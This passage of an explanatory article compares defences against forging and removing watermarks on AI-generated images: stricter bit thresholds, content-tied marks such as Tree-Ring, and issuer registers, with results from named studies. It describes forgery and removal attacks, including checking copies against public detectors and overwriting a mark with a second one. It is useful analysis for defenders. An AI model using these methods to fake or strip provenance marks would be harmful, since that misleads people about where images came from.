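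Forgers may also soon find it easier to check their work. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, expect public detectors to become the norm and note that Google already lets the public query its SynthID watermark detector. Their attack concerns removal, but Bob can also use a public detector to check whether a copied mark will pass.

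### Stricter thresholds and marks tied to content

Lowering the false-alarm rate does little against a good copy. For a 40-bit message, Dong and colleagues calculate that requiring 26 matching bits keeps the rate below 5 percent. Requiring 35 would lower it to about one in 1.4 million, but a copy as accurate as their average would match about 38 bits and pass either test, because its matches don't depend on chance.

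A strict threshold might work better if the service also varied its message. Dong and colleagues tested a service that picks one of 100 messages at random for each picture. The copied marks matched only about 70 percent of the bits, although 73 to 78 percent of the forgeries still passed the 5 percent threshold. With 50,000 collected pictures instead of 5,000, about 94 percent of the forgeries passed, but their marks still matched only about 72 percent of the bits. Requiring a match of 35 bits out of 40, or 87.5 percent, would probably have rejected most of these forgeries, but it would also have rejected many genuine pictures after slight damage. When Dong and colleagues added noise to pictures marked with RivaGAN, one of the methods, the detector read only 77 to 86 percent of the bits correctly.

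Another defense is to tie the mark to what the picture shows. Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the random noise the generator starts from, so the mark becomes part of the composition. Dong and colleagues' attack failed against it. The detector accepted 3 to 6 percent of the forgeries, at a threshold that about 5 percent of unmarked pictures would pass. This shows resistance to only one kind of copying, since the Bochum researchers used other methods to forge such "semantic" marks from a single picture.

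An issuer can also include a short description of the picture in the watermark's message, and a verifier can check that the description matches the picture. The signed watermarks of 2003 used the same idea, with a signature that covered the original. But websites compress and resize pictures, so the check has to tolerate some differences, which a forger can exploit.

### A register of what the issuer released

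Li, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Image Watermarking with Memory Across Reissuance*, combine a content check with a secret key and a register kept by the issuer. Their issuer is a publisher who corrects and rereleases pictures, though an image service could keep a similar register of its output. The mark identifies the original picture and the release, and includes a grid showing when the publisher last approved a change to each region. The register lists the releases and identifies the current one. A verifier can then classify a picture as current, superseded, an edit that the publisher never released, or unknown.

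The mark alone can't show that a publisher has withdrawn a picture, because the copies already online don't change. A verifier with only the picture and the key would have the same information before and after the withdrawal, so it would have to give the same answer.

Li and colleagues put each of 480 photographs through four releases, using AI editors that altered the whole picture every time. The verifier was right in 99.67 percent of tests on released pictures. It recognised 94.09 percent of the unreleased edits and wrongly accepted 2.24 percent as releases.

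The forgery tests copied the entire mark from a current release into 1,920 unreleased edits. The verifier accepted 112 of these edits, up from 34 before the attack, with acceptance rates between 0.4 and 8.3 percent depending on the kind of edit. When three ordinary watermarks used the same register, between 96.5 and 99.8 percent of the copies passed. A register alone therefore gives little protection against copying, because the copied message points to a genuine entry.

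Most of the difference comes from the content check. With a strict version of it, the ordinary watermarks accepted only 2.9 to 5.4 percent of the copies, compared with 7.5 percent for the new method on the same kind of edit. But they also recognised only 67 to 80 percent of genuine current releases, compared with 99.5 percent for the new method.

The new mark is vulnerable to a second mark of the same kind. After Li and colleagues added one with a different key, the verifier no longer recognised any of the 480 current releases. Marks from other methods left 90.6 to 98.8 percent of them recognisable. The verifier classified unrecognised pictures as either unreleased edits or unknown, never as a different release. Bob can therefore stop a picture from being recognised as a current release, but his mark doesn't make the publisher appear to have released something else. He could still start his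 own register and list the picture there, and a judge would then have to compare the dates in the two registers.

Li and colleagues also tried a register without a watermark. It stored a perceptual hash of each release, a short summary that changes little when the picture changes little. With tolerances chosen in advance to allow for compression and resizing, the lookup accepted 14.8 or 31.1 percent of the unreleased edits. With the best tolerance chosen in hindsight, it accepted only 2.6 percent and recognised 99.4 percent of current releases after ordinary processing. The watermark accepted 2.2 percent and recognised 98.2 percent, so a well-tuned lookup might do nearly as well. The watermark has a clearer advantage for tracing a picture's history, because anyone with the key and the list of releases can read most of that history from a copy, without the publisher's editing records.

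The content check has no cryptographic guarantee and can miss small changes. When Li and colleagues altered one cell of the grid, about 0.4 percent of the picture, the verifier accepted the altered image 34.4 percent of the time. A patch that size could hide a face in a crowd or change a number on a sign.

A service accused of making a picture could support its denial by showing that the picture isn't listed in a register. But the service keeps the register and may have a reason to leave out an embarrassing picture. Publishing a dated commitment to the register every day would expose later deletions, but not a picture that the service never entered.
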